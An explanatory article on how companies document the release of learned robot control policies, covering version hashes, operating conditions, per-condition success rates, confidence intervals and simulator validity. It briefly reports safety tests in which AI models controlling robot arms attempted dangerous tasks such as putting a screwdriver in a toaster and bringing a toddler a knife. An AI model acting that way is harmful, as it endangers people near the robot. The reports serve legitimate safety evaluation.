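# Deployment sign-off documents for learned robot policies: test results, untested conditions and do-not-deploy lists

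## What a sign-off record is for

A sign-off record is the document a company relies on when deciding to deploy a new version of a robot's control software. It gives the exact version, the test results and the conditions the robot was not tested in, and it ends with the signatures of the people who decided where the robot may run and under what limits.

Such a document is needed because the way robots get their behaviour has changed. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million single-purpose industrial robots in use, which repeat one job such as spray-painting cars. An engineer typically programs these movements step by step, and another engineer can read the program and predict what the arm will do. A learned policy is a trained model that turns camera images, the state of the robot's joints and often an instruction into movements that nobody has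 written down. In the most common method, people steer the robot through a task many times, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs resemble what the people did.

Many recent learned policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on models trained on images and text. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's VLA as a model that converts vision and language input into motor control. Such a model takes in text, images and joint readings and outputs a stream of numbers that set the motors' next positions.

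### Why a retrained policy needs fresh tests

In an invented example, a robot arm in a warehouse lifts items out of totes (open plastic crates) and lays them in packing trays. The current policy often drops items packaged in shiny foil, so its developer collects demonstrations with foil packaging and retrains it.

In an ordinary program, the fix could go in a branch of code that runs only when the item is shiny. The neural networks inside these policies usually have no such branch. They have weights, often billions of them, and use most of them to compute every movement. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training examples. Because the weights are shared, changes that improve the grip on foil also affect the grip on a cardboard box in dim light at the bottom of a full tote. Most of these side effects are probably small and some are helpful, but the developer can't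 tell in advance which ones will do damage. Training only a small added set of weights doesn't remove the problem, because those weights normally affect every movement too.

Small differences between the old and new versions of a policy grow as the robot interacts with its surroundings. If the new version moves the gripper a few millimetres to the left of where the old one would have put it, the next camera image is different, and so is the movement that follows. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, describes delayed, compounding failures, in which a robot can look competent at each step of a long task while the effect of an early error doesn't appear until a later contact.

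Reading the code doesn't help much, because the old and new versions can run the same program and differ only in their weights. Researchers can find some structure in the weights, but nobody can yet use them to list the situations in which the arm will drop a jar, so testers have to run the robot and count how often it fails.

### Why one success rate is not enough

The candidate is the version of the policy that the developer proposes to release, and the baseline is the version now in use. A trial is one attempt at the task from a defined starting state, scored by a rule the testers set beforehand. A condition is a specified combination of factors, such as dim light with a full tote, and the testers report results separately for each condition.

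A success rate estimated from a limited number of trials is uncertain. A policy that fails one time in ten will still complete ten trials without a fault about a third of the time, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence that a policy is reliable. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the observed trials, at the 95% level unless stated otherwise. More trials make the range narrower.

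In the invented example, the testers ran each version 200 times, 50 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition (invented data) | Baseline successes | Candidate successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light, half-full tote | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Bright light, full tote | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Dim light, half-full tote | 43 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Dim light, full tote | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| All trials | 174 of 200 (87%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

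The candidate is the better policy overall, but in dim light with a full tote it succeeds 64% of the time, against 86% for the baseline it would replace. The intervals for that condition are roughly 50% to 76% for the candidate and 74% to 93% for the baseline. They barely overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The overall rate also depends on the testers' choice to give each condition a quarter of the trials. A warehouse won't have that mix. If 70% of the picks on a night shift come from full totes in dim light, these results predict a success rate of about 74% for the candidate and 86% for the baseline. The upgrade would make that shift's success rate worse, and its manager couldn't have known this from the overall rate of 90%.

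Published results show the same spread. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the product page for an earlier model, gives a progress score of 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.54 on tasks that required new kinds of movement. The unweighted average of the page's five categories is 0.73, well above the score for new kinds of movement. Robocurve, a company that tests robot models, gave three models control of a pair of robot arms and asked for five dangerous actions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20 of 100 trials. It refused in all 20 trials that involved stabbing a baby doll and in none of the 80 trials of the other four tasks, so its overall refusal rate of 20% doesn't match its rate on any single task.

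A single rate also counts all failures equally. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot similar to the invented example, in which a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved metal brackets from bins to trays on live production lines in Hungary and Germany. The company reported 96% success. A third plant that wants the robot would need to know what happened in the other 4%. If the robot grips nothing and retries, it loses a few seconds, but a wrong bracket in the right slot may go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car. Rachman and colleagues also point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

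A robot can complete its task and still behave dangerously along the way, so Kim and colleagues count reliability and robustness as safety evidence only where a study ties them to fewer hazards or unsafe states. An arm that brushes a worker's hand but fills the tray correctly would score a success under a rule that looks only at the tray. A low success rate on harmful tasks does not prove safety either. In Robocurve's tests, MolmoAct2, a policy from the research institute Ai2, completed only 6 of the 71 harmful tasks it attempted, which Robocurve attributed to poor capability rather than safety. A more capable successor could do better at warehouse work and also complete more of the harmful tasks.

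### The parts of the record and its readers

A release decision therefore needs results broken down by condition, a comparison with the baseline, and an account of what the tests left out. The record has eight parts.

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Release and conditions of use | Which exact version, on which robot, for which task and surroundings, and what did it have to achieve to pass? |
| Simulation results | How did the candidate do in a simulator, and how far do those results carry over to the real robot? |
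| Real trials | How often did it succeed in each condition, and how uncertain is each rate? |
| Comparison with the baseline | Where is it better than the version now at work, and where is it worse? |
| Untested conditions | What could occur in use that nobody tried? |
| Do-not-deploy list | Which findings stop the release, and where must the robot not run even if the release goes ahead? |
| Failure recordings | What happened in the failed trials, and can someone else replay it? |
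| Decision | Who approved what, on which grounds, and what would reopen the question? |

No known standard prescribes a document with exactly these parts. Robot-learning researchers, self-driving companies and machinery-safety engineers each have practices that cover some of them, but combining all the parts in one document is a proposal.

Three people will read the record at different times and with different concerns, starting with the person who approves the release. In the invented example, her candidate is better in three conditions and clearly worse in the fourth. She can refuse it, approve it everywhere, or approve it for bright light only. The record has to show results for each condition, because a single average would hide the third option. If her company also writes a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), the record supplies much of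 its evidence.

The shift manager at the site that runs the robot reads the sign-off record next. He needs to know that the approval applies to this arm with this gripper and these totes, that the lights over the packing bench must stay on, and that nobody has tried the policy with glass. He has little use for the training method. He may also be the only one who knows that the site handles glass every December, so the list of untested conditions also gives him a chance to report any that occur there.

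The last reader is an investigator, who opens the record after an accident, perhaps years later. She will ask which version was running, whether the accident happened inside the approved conditions, and what the company knew on the day it signed. If the arm threw a jar out of a full tote at night, the most important parts of the document are the row with 32 successes in 50 and the reason someone gave for accepting that result. She needs the record as it was signed, so the company must not tidy it up afterwards.

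### How it differs from a model card

The model card is the closest thing to a sign-off record that developers publish for their robot models. It is a short public summary of what a model is, how its developer tested it and what its known limits are. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, published on 30 July 2026, is a good example. It covers a VLA small enough to run on the robot itself, and the company distributes this model only to trusted testers.

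This card compares the model with its previous version on two robots introduced late in the model's training. On the SO101, the new version's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours per task increased, while the previous version never exceeded 6.7%. On the Dexmate, the new version rose from 24.4% to 75.6% and the previous one from 13.3% to 33.3%. The card doesn't give the number of trials or any intervals, so readers can't tell how precise these rates are. A rate of 53.3% could come from 8 successes in 15 trials or from 80 in 150. The true rate could lie anywhere from about 30% to 75% in the first case, and from about 45% to 61% in the second.

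In the card's one-sentence entry for known limitations, Google DeepMind states that the model has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike its training and to control robots with many joints. A site manager can't turn that into a rule, because he can't tell which of his tasks are unlike the training. The safety section is more useful. There the company explains that it evaluated the model mainly on two-armed robots standing in place, so the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control are outside the current scope. This is close to an entry on a do-not-deploy list, and it includes the reason. It is easy to miss, because Parada, in an announcement published the same day, presents the larger model, Gemini Robotics 2, as able to control a full humanoid "from feet to fingertips", and a buyer who confused the two models would apply the wrong limits.

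Google DeepMind also says it tracked measures including collision rates and motion quality on specific robots, but it does not give the values. It recommends adding further layers around the model: a reasoning model to catch unsafe requests, conventional controllers for collision-free motion and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

The second card from that day covers a planning model, which reads the scene, breaks a job into steps and hands them to a VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model underneath, for known limitations. A list of limits drawn up for text and images could miss failures that appear when a model controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals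 and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in text, but when controlling the robot they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates, and they tested Anthropic's models, not Google's.

The ER 2 card, however, refers readers to the release post for results and to a separate technical report for the newer safety tests. The post, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), reports 57.4% accuracy at judging how far along a task is, among other figures. The card also prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that could rule out a good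 deal of factory work, and it leaves the site to decide which jobs remain.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, its safety page for the earlier 1.5 models, more openly leaves the same decision to the user. It says that the models should stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", that the company hasn't tested the models on every make of robot, and that users are responsible for safe use. *ARC* (2026), a preprint that proposes its own certification scheme, identifies the same gap: a benchmark can check a model's behaviour under test, but it doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

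None of this makes the cards bad model cards, because a developer writes one for every possible user, before anyone has chosen a robot, a task or a building. A sign-off record covers one version in one kind of place. With On-Device 2, the card and the sign-off record can't describe the same weights for long. Parada reports that the model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, and a policy retrained in this way is a new candidate that hasn't been tested. Internal records may also contain far more than the public cards, presumably including collision rates at a company that tracks them.

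A general news search found no full sign-off record published by a robot developer. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such a document would attract little press and might be part of a customer contract. Parts of a record can be made public. Robocurve published logs and three-camera video for all 300 of its trials, including the 25 that ended because an arm overheated, so that readers can recalculate the results without them. However, Robocurve is an outside evaluator and has no release to approve.

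## Fix the release, its conditions of use and its pass criteria before testing

A test result applies to the whole robot, of which the learned policy is only one part. The same weights can perform differently on a second arm if its camera sits a centimetre lower or its gripper has softer fingers. Before the first trial, the company therefore has to write down exactly what it is testing, where it intends the robot to work and which results would count as a pass. If it waits for the results, it can easily choose the description and threshold that suit the release best, even without bad intent.

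### Identifying the release

Developers store a policy's weights in a file called a checkpoint. The top of the record should give the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. An investigator can then check years later whether the file on the robot is the one the company approved. A name such as "packing version 7" doesn't allow that check, because someone could replace the file and keep the name.

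The sign-off document lists the training data version and the parent policy (the one the developer started from when retraining) next to the hash. If the developer later discovers, for example, that a batch of demonstrations came from a badly mounted camera, these entries help identify which releases learned from it. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a governance failure if a team can't name the recordings, labels and processing steps behind a policy after an unexpected fault, even if the policy didn't cause the fault.

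More software runs between the weights and the motors. Many large policies output a short sequence of proposed movements, called an action chunk, perhaps 5 to 10 times a second, and a conventional controller turns these into motor commands 100 to 1,000 times a second. The chunk length, the smoothing, and the limits on speed and force all affect the robot's motion. Yang and colleagues therefore want the record to include these settings, the age at which a proposed movement expires, and the events that make the robot switch to a safer controller.

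They also give a hypothetical case that shows why calibration matters. One laboratory reports that its policy folds cloth successfully 82% of the time, and a second laboratory, with a different arm, gripper and camera mounting, gets 61%. The method may be fragile, or the second laboratory's camera may be 8 mm out of line with its arm, or its control loop may run at 20 cycles a second instead of 50. If neither laboratory recorded these details, nobody can find out which explanation is right.

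Published research often leaves such details out. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report card for policies moved from one robot to another. The card lists the source and target robots, the parts that carry over, the changed components, the new training data and the extent of retraining. It also covers calibration, control rate, robot time, safety stops, interventions, the final evaluation trials and the causes of failure. When the researchers filled in the card for nine groups of published methods, they couldn't find counts of safety events, interventions or recoveries for seven groups, or enough detail on set-up or calibration for three. A company that builds on a published policy will probably have to collect this information itself.

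When a general-purpose AI model plans the work and calls a learned policy as one of its tools, the release also includes the surrounding software, the memory of past attempts and the limit on the number of actions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by Grid Robotics, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one robot benchmark that differ in the task knowledge they supply and the number of actions they allow. It also cites a system that improved substantially when its developers added a memory of past attempts without changing the planner or the policy.

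Yang and colleagues propose a release package with ten items, shown here with entries for the invented packing robot.

| Item in the release package | Entry for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Policy checkpoint | Weights file and its hash |
| Software environment | Inference program, library versions, chunk length, smoothing |
| Robot and end-effector specifications | Arm model and serial number, gripper model, finger pads |
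| Sensor and firmware versions | Each camera's model and firmware, arm firmware |
| Calibration results | Date and remaining camera-to-arm error in millimetres |
| Task definitions | One item from tote to tray, with the scoring rule |
| Randomisation ranges | Limits within which light, tote fill and item positions vary |
| Run-level outcomes | One row per trial |
| Intervention logs | Each time a person stopped or helped the robot, and why |
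| Representative failure videos | Recordings of typical failed trials |

Testers can fill in the first seven rows before the trials and the last three from the results. The package doesn't mention the parent policy or the training data, and it has no separate entry for the low-level controllers. Yang and colleagues designed it for a research team that wants to show that a policy works on a second arm. They present it as a worked hypothetical, so it hasn't been tried in the field. They separately recommend a release record for choosing between models, which holds the results for each condition, the checkpoint, the training data version, the hardware target and the threshold decisions. This is close to a sign-off record, and a company could reasonably combine the two lists.

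### Changes that make it a different release

Under Yang and colleagues' rule, changing any safety-relevant component creates a new unit, which the company has to assess again. In another of their hypothetical examples, a camera firmware update leaves the weights, their hash and the 96% success rate unchanged, but raises the 99th percentile of the robot's response time from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past a deadline of 100.

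Without some limit, this rule would require a site to reassess the robot every time a technician recalibrates a camera, and the site would soon ignore the rule. A workable version would give every component either an exact value or a tolerance, though this is a proposal and not established practice. A new checkpoint, another gripper model, new firmware or a changed chunk length would always make a new release. A recalibration wouldn't if the remaining error stayed below a limit such as 2 mm. Testers would also need evidence for the tolerance, because trials run only on a freshly calibrated arm don't show how the policy performs with 2 mm of error.

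For each new release, the company has to either repeat every trial or explain in writing why the old results it relies on still apply.

### Writing the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions in which the company intends the system to work. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, argues that robots need a broader version, the site envelope, which adds workflow rules, network quality, the density of people and the limits of what the model can understand. For example, an arm may be able to lift an object but still be outside its envelope because the policy can't tell a prohibited item from an ordinary one. For a policy that takes instructions in words, the permitted instructions are therefore a condition of use, just as lighting is.

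Each factor needs a range that someone on site can check. Two people can disagree about whether a given evening has "normal warehouse lighting", but they can check a range in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface, with a cheap meter. The record must also state where to hold the meter, because the bottom of a deep tote can be much darker than the bench beside it.

| Factor | Range in the invented ODD | How the site checks it |
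|---|---|---|
| Objects | Listed products, 50 to 800 g, in cardboard, plastic or foil | Product code |
| Light | 100 to 700 lux | Meter on the floor of an empty tote |
| Clutter | One tote, filled no higher than the rim | By eye |
| People nearby | Nobody inside the marked area while the arm moves | Laser scanner |
| Instructions | One fixed English sentence | Locked setting |
| Robot units | Arms on a list of serial numbers | Label on the base |

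Testers can't try every combination of factors. Six factors with three levels each would give 729 conditions, and running 50 trials in each would mean 36,450 trials, which would take more than 600 hours at one trial a minute. Testers have to choose the factors most likely to affect the result, vary those, and hold the others at recorded values. The results are evidence of how the policy performs only at the values used in the trials.

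In the invented example, the testers vary light and tote fill. Standard light ("bright" in the earlier table) is 300 to 700 lux, and dim light is at least 100 but below 300 lux. In a sparse tote ("half-full" in the earlier table), the items reach no higher than half the tote's depth, and in a full tote they reach higher. For each of the four combinations of light and fill, the testers prepare 50 layouts, which are recorded arrangements of items that they can rebuild for both the candidate and the baseline.

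| Condition (invented) | Expected share of picks | Layouts | Required lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard light, sparse tote | 40% | 50 | 0.75 |
| Standard light, full tote | 30% | 50 | 0.75 |
| Dim light, sparse tote | 10% | 50 | 0.75 |
| Dim light, full tote | 20% | 50 | 0.75 |

The shares could come from the warehouse's order log and a few weeks of light readings. Testers can use them to combine the separate results into an estimate for the whole site, but shouldn't use them to decide how many trials each condition gets. If the testers divided the 200 trials by expected use, dim light with a sparse tote would get 20, and two failures there would be enough to miss the requirement.

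The share of use in each condition will also change over time. Yang and colleagues work through an example with success rates of 98%, 95%, 86% and 94% in four conditions. When the weakest condition grows from 5% to 20% of use, with most of the increase coming from the strongest condition's share, the average falls from 96.2% to 94.25%, even though the robot performs as well as before in every condition. The record should therefore keep the assumed shares.

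### Success criteria that two people apply alike

A pass criterion such as "the item is neatly in the tray" leaves the result to the scorer's judgment. In the invented example, a trial succeeds if one item lies wholly inside the tray within 30 seconds of the start signal, the tray camera shows no tear in the item's packaging, and nobody has touched the robot or the items. If a person intervenes, the trial counts as a failure because nobody can know how it would have ended.

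Yang and colleagues ask teams to define safety violations separately from task success. The invented rule lists two violations: contact with anything other than the items, the tote and the tray, and an item landing off the bench. For every trial, the testers report whether the task succeeded and whether a safety violation occurred.

Vague categories led scorers to disagree in two recent studies, although the scorers were judging publications, not robots. When three members of Domae's team independently classified 21 groups of robot-learning methods, they all agreed on what the robots shared for 16 groups, but on where the remaining work lay for only 10. Most of these disagreements concerned the blurred boundary between adjusting the robot's control interface and handling the physical contact that follows, and the team had to add a rule for such cases afterwards. *Robotic Foundation Models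 for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) used a criterion called "low-data adaptation". OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations to learn a new task, which an AI scorer accepted as low but a human expert didn't.

An easy way to find such gaps before testing is to have two people separately score the same 30 practice videos, including awkward cases such as an item that lands on the tray's edge. Where their scores differ, the testers rewrite the rule. The practice trials must not count towards the final result. Domae and colleagues likewise want trials used to improve a system kept separate from those used to measure it.

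### Setting thresholds on the lower end of the interval

The invented site requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.75 because it estimates that the packer at the next bench can handle one failed pick in four without stopping the line. Any threshold needs a similar reason based on the application. Applying the threshold to the lower end of the interval rather than the observed rate makes the developer responsible for supplying enough evidence. A policy that succeeds in 38 of 50 trials has an observed rate of 76%, but its true rate could be as low as 63%.

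The record must also state how the lower bound is calculated. Yang and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because it works well with few trials and with rates near 0 or 100%. Under that method the candidate needs 44 successes in 50, since 43 give a lower bound of 0.738. Their own release rule, however, uses a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the low side instead of splitting it between the two ends, and 43 successes would pass. The baseline, which is already in use, scored exactly 43 in each of the two dim conditions, so whether it meets the site's rule depends on a statistical choice that few managers would notice.

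Passing in every condition is harder than it looks. If trials are independent, a policy with a true success rate of 90% in all four conditions has about a 77% chance of reaching 44 successes in a given condition, but only about a 35% chance of doing so in all four. A policy with a true rate of 95% would pass all four about 95% of the time. A company that considers 90% good enough should plan more trials per condition, because lowering the threshold after seeing the results would defeat its purpose.

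The grouping of trials into conditions must also stay fixed. Otherwise, a team that had seen the candidate's 32 successes in 50 could decide that light and tote fill were unimportant, pool the trials, report 180 successes in 200, and pass with a lower end of 0.85.

### Why a good average can't make up for a failed condition

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical warehouse policy that succeeds 96% of the time overall. It succeeds only 78% of the time when the light is low and part of the shelf is hidden, which happens in 5% of use, and 97% of the time otherwise. The team had required a lower bound of 90% in that condition, and no number of further trials at the 78% rate would meet it. The policy stays at its current stage while the team collects more data, improves the cameras or the lighting, or removes the condition from the ODD.

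Low light has little effect on the average. Even if the robot failed every low-light pick, the overall success rate would still be 92%. In 10,000 picks, the 500 in low light would produce 110 of the 395 failures. Weighting by expected use can even make the result look better. In the invented example, it raises the candidate's average from 90% to 92% because the condition where the candidate does badly makes up 25% of the trials but only 20% of expected picks.

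A team can reasonably rely on average performance when all failures are about equally serious, but not when failures cluster in one shift or can hurt someone. Ando similarly argues that high maintenance costs reduce a robot's value and can be weighed against its benefits, but that unacceptable physical harm or uncontrolled operation outside the intended limits rules out deployment, however well the robot does its task.

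A high success rate likewise should not offset a failure on safety or response time. Yang and colleagues require a policy to meet limits on success, unsafe actions and response time in every safety-critical condition. They give a hypothetical comparison of two picking models over 1,000 trials each, with a limit of 1% on the upper bound of the unsafe action rate and 100 milliseconds on the 99th-percentile response time. Model A succeeds in 94% of trials but fails both limits, with 12 unsafe actions, an upper bound of 1.91% and a response time of 180 milliseconds. Model B succeeds in 91% of trials and meets both limits, with 2 unsafe actions, an upper bound of 0.60% and a response time of 60 milliseconds. Testers still have to show that model B's success rate is high enough in each critical condition.

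Such a rule requires someone to decide in advance which conditions are critical. The invented site treats all four of its conditions as critical, which is practical for so few but would be much less so for forty.

### A catalogue of industrial criteria

A company writing its first set of criteria can start from an existing list. Kube and colleagues compiled 149 criteria for robot models in industry, covering eleven areas such as safety, precision, real-time performance and integration cost. They assessed 324 published models against all of them. Because this required 48,276 decisions, they had a language model, GPT-5.1, judge one criterion for one paper at a time and told it to count a criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it.

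Gemini Robotics 1.5 met the most criteria, 18 of 149 (12%). Safety and compliance was the weakest area, where only 3.4% of the models met at least one criterion, compared with 76% for adaptability.

To check the scoring, an expert assessed three of the models by hand and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6% of the decisions. Most of this agreement was on unmet criteria. The expert considered only 31 of the 447 criteria met, so a scorer who always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of those 31 and credited 8 that the expert rejected. The low totals are therefore believable, but they measure only what developers published, and a developer may have tested a safety function without reporting it.

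The catalogue is more useful in a sign-off record as a list of questions than as a score. Some of its criteria cover ambiguous commands, which hardly matter for a packing arm with one locked instruction. Others cover sensor replacement, and the invented site should answer those before it has to replace a camera.

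## Record simulation results and what they show about the real robot

A simulator is a program that models the robot, the objects around it and the pictures its cameras would take, so that testers can run a policy without a robot. Simulated runs are fast and cost little. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran a policy through 200 scenes in 38 minutes on rented graphics processors, for $3.49. The 200 real trials of the invented packing robot would probably take at least a full working day, because someone has to rebuild the tote before each one.

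More runs give a more precise estimate of a policy's success rate in the simulator. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of its runs. The 95% interval is 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 runs and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. But if simulated foil is less slippery than real foil, the estimate will be wrong for the warehouse however many runs it is based on.

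### Three uses of simulation

Developers use simulation to catch regressions, search for failures and estimate how often the real robot will succeed. The record should list these uses separately because each needs different evidence.

A regression is a condition in which the candidate does worse than the baseline. To look for regressions before running real trials, testers run both versions on the same simulated scenes with the same random seeds (numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable). This comparison can be useful even if the simulated success rates are wrong, as long as the simulator ranks the two versions correctly, so the record needs evidence that it ranked earlier versions correctly. If the candidate does worse in simulated dim light, testers know to run the first real trials in dim light.

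When testers search a simulator for scenes in which the policy fails, they need to repeat a failure on the real robot to confirm it, and one confirmed failure is enough to act on. The success rate during a search means little, because testers choose the scenes for their difficulty. In *ROBOGATE*, Azuki Kim (2026) ran a scripted controller on a simulated arm 10,000 times with scenes spread evenly over eight factors such as friction and weight, then another 10,000 times with scenes near the border between success and failure. The controller succeeded in 33.3% of the first batch and 63.9% of the second. The arm and the controller were the same, so the difference came from the choice of scenes. Failures found in a search can go on the list of conditions to test or exclude, but a search that finds none doesn't rule them out.

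Estimating real-world success from simulation needs the most evidence. The testers have to run the policy on the real robot in some of the simulated scenes, measure the simulator's error, and correct for it.

### What to record about the runs

| Entry in the record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Simulator, version, physics and rendering settings | An update changes the results and looks like a change in the policy |
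| Scenes, and how the testers chose them | Readers take results from a search for ordinary performance |
| Whether the policy trained in the same simulator | A high score may only show that the policy memorised the set-up |
| Random seeds | Nobody can repeat a failed run |
| Camera images, robot state and action units passed between policy and simulator | A wiring fault looks like a bad policy |
| Changes to the wrapper, the code that connects the two | Two teams get different scores from the same weights |
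| Excluded runs, with the reason for each | The team can drop inconvenient results |
| One row per run, including crashes | Nobody can recalculate the rates |

The entries on wiring and wrappers matter because these details can decide the result. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, built common software for testing VLAs in 14 simulated benchmarks and tried to reproduce published scores. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, one model's success rate fell from 97.8% to 42% when they took the robot's state from the wrong source. With another model, a different convention for writing down rotations cut success on long tasks from 95% to 56%. Neither model's weights had changed. Choi and colleagues found these faults only by comparing intermediate values with the original developers' code, and their software now saves the full configuration with every result.

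Scoring code can be wrong too. In the benchmark that Kshirsagar and Rypkema used, a robot arm has 15 seconds to pick up a box and put it inside a circle on the table. In 5 of the 200 scenes the box starts directly above the circle, and the scoring code recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything that mattered. A policy that never moved would have scored 2.5%. One of their weak policies scored 7.5% with these scenes and 5.1% without them.

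They exclude completions in under a second, watch the recording of every claimed success, and report results out of the remaining 195 scenes with a Wilson interval. The exclusion is convincing because the same five scenes, and no others, finished early for every policy whose results they kept. The invented company should likewise exclude scenes for both versions or for neither. It should also be wary of dropping runs in which the simulator crashed, because if crashes are more common in crowded totes, this removes the hardest scenes. Testers should also check a sample of the runs marked as failures, since the program may have marked some of them wrongly.

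The same experiment shows why a simulated result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. Kshirsagar and Rypkema trained three copies of a simple policy on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies succeeded in 5.1%, 11.8% and 2.6% of scenes.

### Deciding which results to admit

Some simulated results will come from outside the company or from an improvised set-up. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) give a rule for reporting such results in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. They ran six released robot models on the LIBERO benchmark and labelled each model's results as protocol-faithful, near-reproduction or pending verification. All the results stay in the tables, but only protocol-faithful ones enter strict comparisons. They also record each model's checkpoint, commands, outputs and any departure from the benchmark's procedure, and log technical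 failures such as timeouts separately from task scores.

Under this rule, the model with the highest score on the standard tasks, 98.10%, doesn't count as the winner because it is still pending verification. A company could use the same labels in a sign-off record and let only protocol-faithful results support a release, though this would be a new use for the labels.

Wang and colleagues also show that models with similar scores on a standard benchmark can perform very differently when conditions change. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, the three protocol-faithful models were within 1.36 percentage points of each other. When the researchers varied the camera position, robot, lighting, background, image noise and layout, the gap grew to 14.62 points. GR00T-N1.7 fell from 97.9%, the highest ordinary score of the three, to 75.1%, while π0.5 fell from 96.5%, the lowest, to 85.3%. "Industrial" in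 the paper's title refers to the origin of the models. The tasks are not industrial, and all the tests took place in simulation.

### How to measure agreement with the real robot

Researchers usually test several policies both in the simulator and on the robot and compare the two sets of success rates. They report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line (1 is a perfect fit), and the mean maximum rank violation, which measures errors in the simulator's ranking. To calculate the second, they find the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. They then average these differences over all policies, so 0 means a perfect ranking.

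| Policy version (invented data) | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 40% |

The correlation here is high, at 0.89, even though the simulator wrongly ranks B ahead of A. The rank violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, which averages to about 0.07. The simulated success rates are also 5 to 20 points too low, which neither metric measures. Agreement of this kind can support a check for regressions, but not a statement such as "the robot will succeed 90% of the time".

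Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used both measures to test a new kind of simulator. The Google DeepMind team retrained Veo 2, a video-generation model, on recordings of robots. It takes the current camera pictures and the robot's planned positions and generates the pictures that should follow. The policy responds to those pictures with its next movements, and the cycle repeats for 8 seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure. Ordinary simulators instead calculate forces and contacts from equations, and someone has to build a 3D model of every object.

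The team compared eight versions of its on-device policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later experiments. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The team then used an image editor to add either unfamiliar objects, distracting soft toys or a coloured cloth to the starting pictures, and rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. The video model correctly predicted that the team's best policy would perform worst with a new object to pick up, better with the cloth and best with the toys. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation 0.06. Both figures come from only a handful of conditions, and even with five, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.86 would run from about −0.1 to 0.99. All the policies the team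 compared on new objects did badly, which made them hard to tell apart.

The video model may be more useful for finding failures. The team generated scenes with hazards and vague instructions and looked for unsafe behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Testing the hand scene on a real robot with a real person would have been hard to justify without simulating it first.

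This simulator has serious limits for the invented packing robot. Choromanski and colleagues report that it has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. A full tote consists largely of small objects touching each other. The packing trials also last up to 30 seconds, nearly four times as long as the generated videos. The company might use such a model to try out new lighting, but it shouldn't rely on it to count dropped jars. Since the developer of the policy also built the evaluator, a check by someone else would be useful.

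### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim that corrects the simulator's average with a small number of real trials. The testers first run the policy on the robot and in the simulator in the same scenes. They subtract each simulated result from the real one and average the differences. Then they add this average to the mean result over many further simulated scenes:

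**Estimate = simulated mean over many scenes + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes**

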